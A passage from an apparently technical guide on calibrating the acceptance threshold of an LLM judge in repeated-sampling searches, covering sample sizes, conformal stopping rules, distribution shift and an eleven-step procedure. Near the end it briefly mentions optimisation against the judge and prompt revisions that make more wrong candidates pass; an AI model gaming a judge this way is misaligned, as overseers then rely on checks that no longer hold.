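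The operator should therefore collect calibration searches with acceptance switched off, so that the system rejects every candidate until the budget runs out. These searches also account for the effect of feedback on the search. A live search receives only rejections until it stops, so up to that point it follows the same path as a calibration search, provided the feedback doesn't depend on the threshold.

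A search that would have found a correct answer at try 30 can stop falsely at try 5. To cover such cases, the operator can record the highest score given to a wrong candidate in every search, not just the failed ones. A threshold set from these scores limits false stops as a share of all searches. It is slightly stricter than necessary, because a search might stop on a correct candidate before reaching the wrong one.

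### How many failed searches to collect

The smallest usable sample comes from the calculation behind the rule of three. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%, an operator with 59 failed searches can use the highest maximum as the threshold and have 95% confidence in a 5% limit. The general rule is

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With fewer searches, E-valuator's algorithm sets the threshold to infinity, so in the swapped version the search never accepts anything. Larger samples allow a lower threshold. The table gives the number of failed searches needed for 95% confidence.

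| Limit on false stops | Threshold at the highest maximum | At the second-highest | At the third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Collecting more than the minimum is worthwhile because, with 59 searches, a single freak score or a single correct answer that a reviewer has marked as wrong is enough to set the threshold. With 124, the operator can ignore the two highest scores.

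The alternative is to measure the judge's false positive rate on single candidates. Limiting the chance of a false stop to 5% over 50 tries requires a rate of about 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, the judge must reject about 2,900 wrong candidates without accepting any, which is almost as many verdicts as in 59 searches of 50 tries. But this calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is as unlikely for many candidates from one task as it was for repeated red-teaming tries on one behaviour. Calibrating on whole searches requires only the searches to be independent, not the candidates within them.

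Confirming that 59 searches failed could mean labelling all 2,950 candidates. Recording the highest-scoring wrong candidate in every search takes much less work, because a reviewer can check candidates from the highest score down and stop at the first wrong one. The resulting limit applies to all searches, so an operator mainly concerned about false stops on hard tasks should use mostly hard tasks.

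Some methods need fewer searches because they guarantee only the average false stop rate. With 19 failed searches and the threshold at the highest maximum, that rate averages at most 5% over all the samples the operator might have drawn. But the operator has only one sample, and the chance that its threshold keeps the rate within 5% could be as low as 62%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports the same problem with a much larger sample. A threshold at the highest of 5,000 control scores has a nominal error rate of 0.02%, but only 63% of samples produce a threshold with an error rate that low.

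Even a large sample won't produce a usable threshold if the judge can't separate the candidates it scores highest. Judge A, from the section on best-of-n sampling, gives its top score to 5% of wrong answers. Over 50 tries, 92% of failed searches would contain a top score, so the threshold would equal the top score and no candidate could exceed it. The operator could cut the budget to one try, find a better judge or add a second check. If the second check passed 5% of the wrong candidates it received, a budget of 20 tries would keep false stops just under 5%.

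### Conformal rules for when to stop sampling

Conformal methods also use labelled cases to set a threshold, without assuming anything about how good the judge is. They do assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new task with any calibration task would not change the probabilities. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conf-Gen* that this assumption applies to whole sequences of answers, so the answers within one search can depend on each other.

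Several of these methods guarantee that a set of answers contains a good one. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), a model adds answers to a set, leaving out near-duplicates and those of low estimated quality, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold. The operator can then have, for example, 95% confidence that at least 90% of new prompts will get a set with an acceptable answer. A set with one good answer and 19 bad ones counts as a success. This guarantee may suit a radiologist who chooses from a list of draft reports, but it doesn't help a loop that returns a single answer.

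Quach and colleagues choose the threshold with a general method called Learn-then-Test. For each possible threshold, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is above the limit $\varepsilon$. If $x$ of $n$ calibration prompts fail, the p-value is $P(\text{Bin}(n,\varepsilon) \le x)$. With 200 prompts and a limit of 10%, a threshold passes the test if at most 12 prompts fail, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce so few failures only 3.2% of the time. Testing many thresholds normally increases the risk that a bad one passes. Learn-then-Test can avoid this by testing them in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first that doesn't pass.

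In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt, the average failure rate never exceeded the limit. *SAFER* (2025) similarly calibrates the number of samples, and gives no answer if even the maximum number allowed can't meet the limit. *Conf-Gen* extends the idea to other outputs, including a series of attempts by an agent, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples.

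*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to limiting false stops. It presents a method for deciding when a reasoning model should stop thinking and answer. The method counts an error when the model's confidence passes an upper threshold and its answer is wrong. A lower threshold, which rises during the run, ends attempts whose confidence isn't growing fast enough.

The researchers calibrated the threshold on 50 randomly selected competition problems and repeated this for 40 such selections. Thresholds that only just kept the error rate within the limit on those 50 problems often failed to do so on the remaining ones. After they added an allowance for the small sample, the error rate on new problems stayed below the limit. But this rate is a share of all tasks, so if one search in ten fails, a 5% limit could still let half of the failed searches stop falsely.

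*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies Learn-then-Test to the whole stopping procedure instead of to the scores alone. A search with a second check also needs to be calibrated as a whole. The operator can give each candidate its usual score if it passes the second check and zero if it doesn't, then calibrate on those combined scores.

A stopping rule with a guarantee may save no computation. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a rule that stops sampling once the most common answer is known with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the rule can't stop before the 53rd sample even if every answer is the same, so it saves nothing with a budget of 20. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) sensibly proposes comparing every learned stopping rule with a fixed budget that has passed the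 same certification.

### When the guarantee no longer holds

All these guarantees require new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also missed it in those 14 cases, at all seven adjustment speeds tested.

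Wang and colleagues had better results. Their error rate stayed within the limit when they calibrated on questions from one subject and tested on another, possibly because they counted false stops as a share of all tasks. A model that is less confident on unfamiliar questions stops less often, which keeps this share low. Kotte instead limited the share of returned answers that are wrong. Withholding more answers lowers that share only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the rest.

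Kotte also shows when no threshold could work. If a share $\mu$ of a system's answers are wrong and the operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ of the returned answers to be wrong, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers, however good its scores are. If half of the answers are wrong and the target is 10%, the system has to withhold at least 44%. An operator can calculate this from a small labelled sample before starting any calibration.

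The guarantee can also hold overall but fail for one type of task, and Quach and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do so. If a tenth of failed searches involve a type of task that the judge handles badly, half of those searches could end in a false stop without the overall rate exceeding a 5% limit. Setting a separate threshold for each type prevents this, but requires 59 failed searches per type, or 295 for five types.

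Changes to the search have the same effect as changes to the tasks. Suppose a threshold lets 5% of failed searches stop falsely over 50 tries, and errors are independent. Raising the budget to 200 tries would increase false stops to 19%. Keeping 50 tries but switching to a generator whose wrong answers pass three times as often would increase them to 14%. The switch is a realistic risk because Iyengar found that verifiers' false positive rates rise with the generator's capability.

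Optimising against the judge is worse, because it produces the kinds of wrong candidate that the judge tends to accept. Feedback within a search does not weaken the guarantee if the calibration searches used the same feedback. Reinforcement learning changes the generator with every update, so a threshold calibrated before training has no guarantee afterwards. A threshold also loses its guarantee if a developer later revises prompts until more candidates pass.

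### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. **Define success.** Write down what makes a candidate correct and who or what decides. The judge that stops the search can't also supply these labels.
2. **Fix the search.** Settle the generator, the prompts, the judge, the feedback, any second check and the maximum number of tries. The guarantee will cover only this combination.
3. **Choose the limit.** Decide what share of failed searches may end in a false stop, and with what confidence. Use a stricter limit if most tasks are beyond the generator, because failed searches will then greatly outnumber successful ones.
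4. **Collect tasks.** Draw them at random from the work the system will actually do. If some types of task are much harder or riskier than others, plan a separate sample for each.
5. **Run every search to the end.** Switch acceptance off, let each search use its full budget and save every candidate and score.
6. **Label the candidates.** Treat doubtful ones as wrong, which can only raise the threshold. Continue until there are at least 59 failed searches for a 5% limit or 299 for a 1% limit, and preferably twice as many.
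7. **Set the threshold.** Sort the highest scores from the failed searches and use the table above to see how far down the list the threshold can be. If the operator compared several judges or scoring methods, this step needs searches that played no part in the comparison.
8. **Check what the threshold loses.** Apply it to the searches that contained a correct candidate and count how many would still stop on one. If there are too few, improve the judge, add a second check or reduce the number of tries, then return to step 5.
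9. **Put the rule to use.** Let the search return nothing when no candidate passes, and record the versions of the generator and judge with every result.
10. **Keep testing it.** Run some searches with acceptance switched off and label them. If seven or more of 60 new failed searches exceed the threshold, recalibrate, because this would happen only 3% of the time at a true rate of 5%. For a check after every failed search, start an e-value at 1, multiply it by 3 when a search exceeds the threshold and by 0.89 when it doesn't, and recalibrate if it reaches 20.
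11. **Recalibrate after any change.** This includes a new generator or judge, different prompts or feedback, a larger budget, a new mix of tasks, and any training that used the judge's verdicts. Until the new calibration is complete, have a person or an independent test confirm every acceptance.
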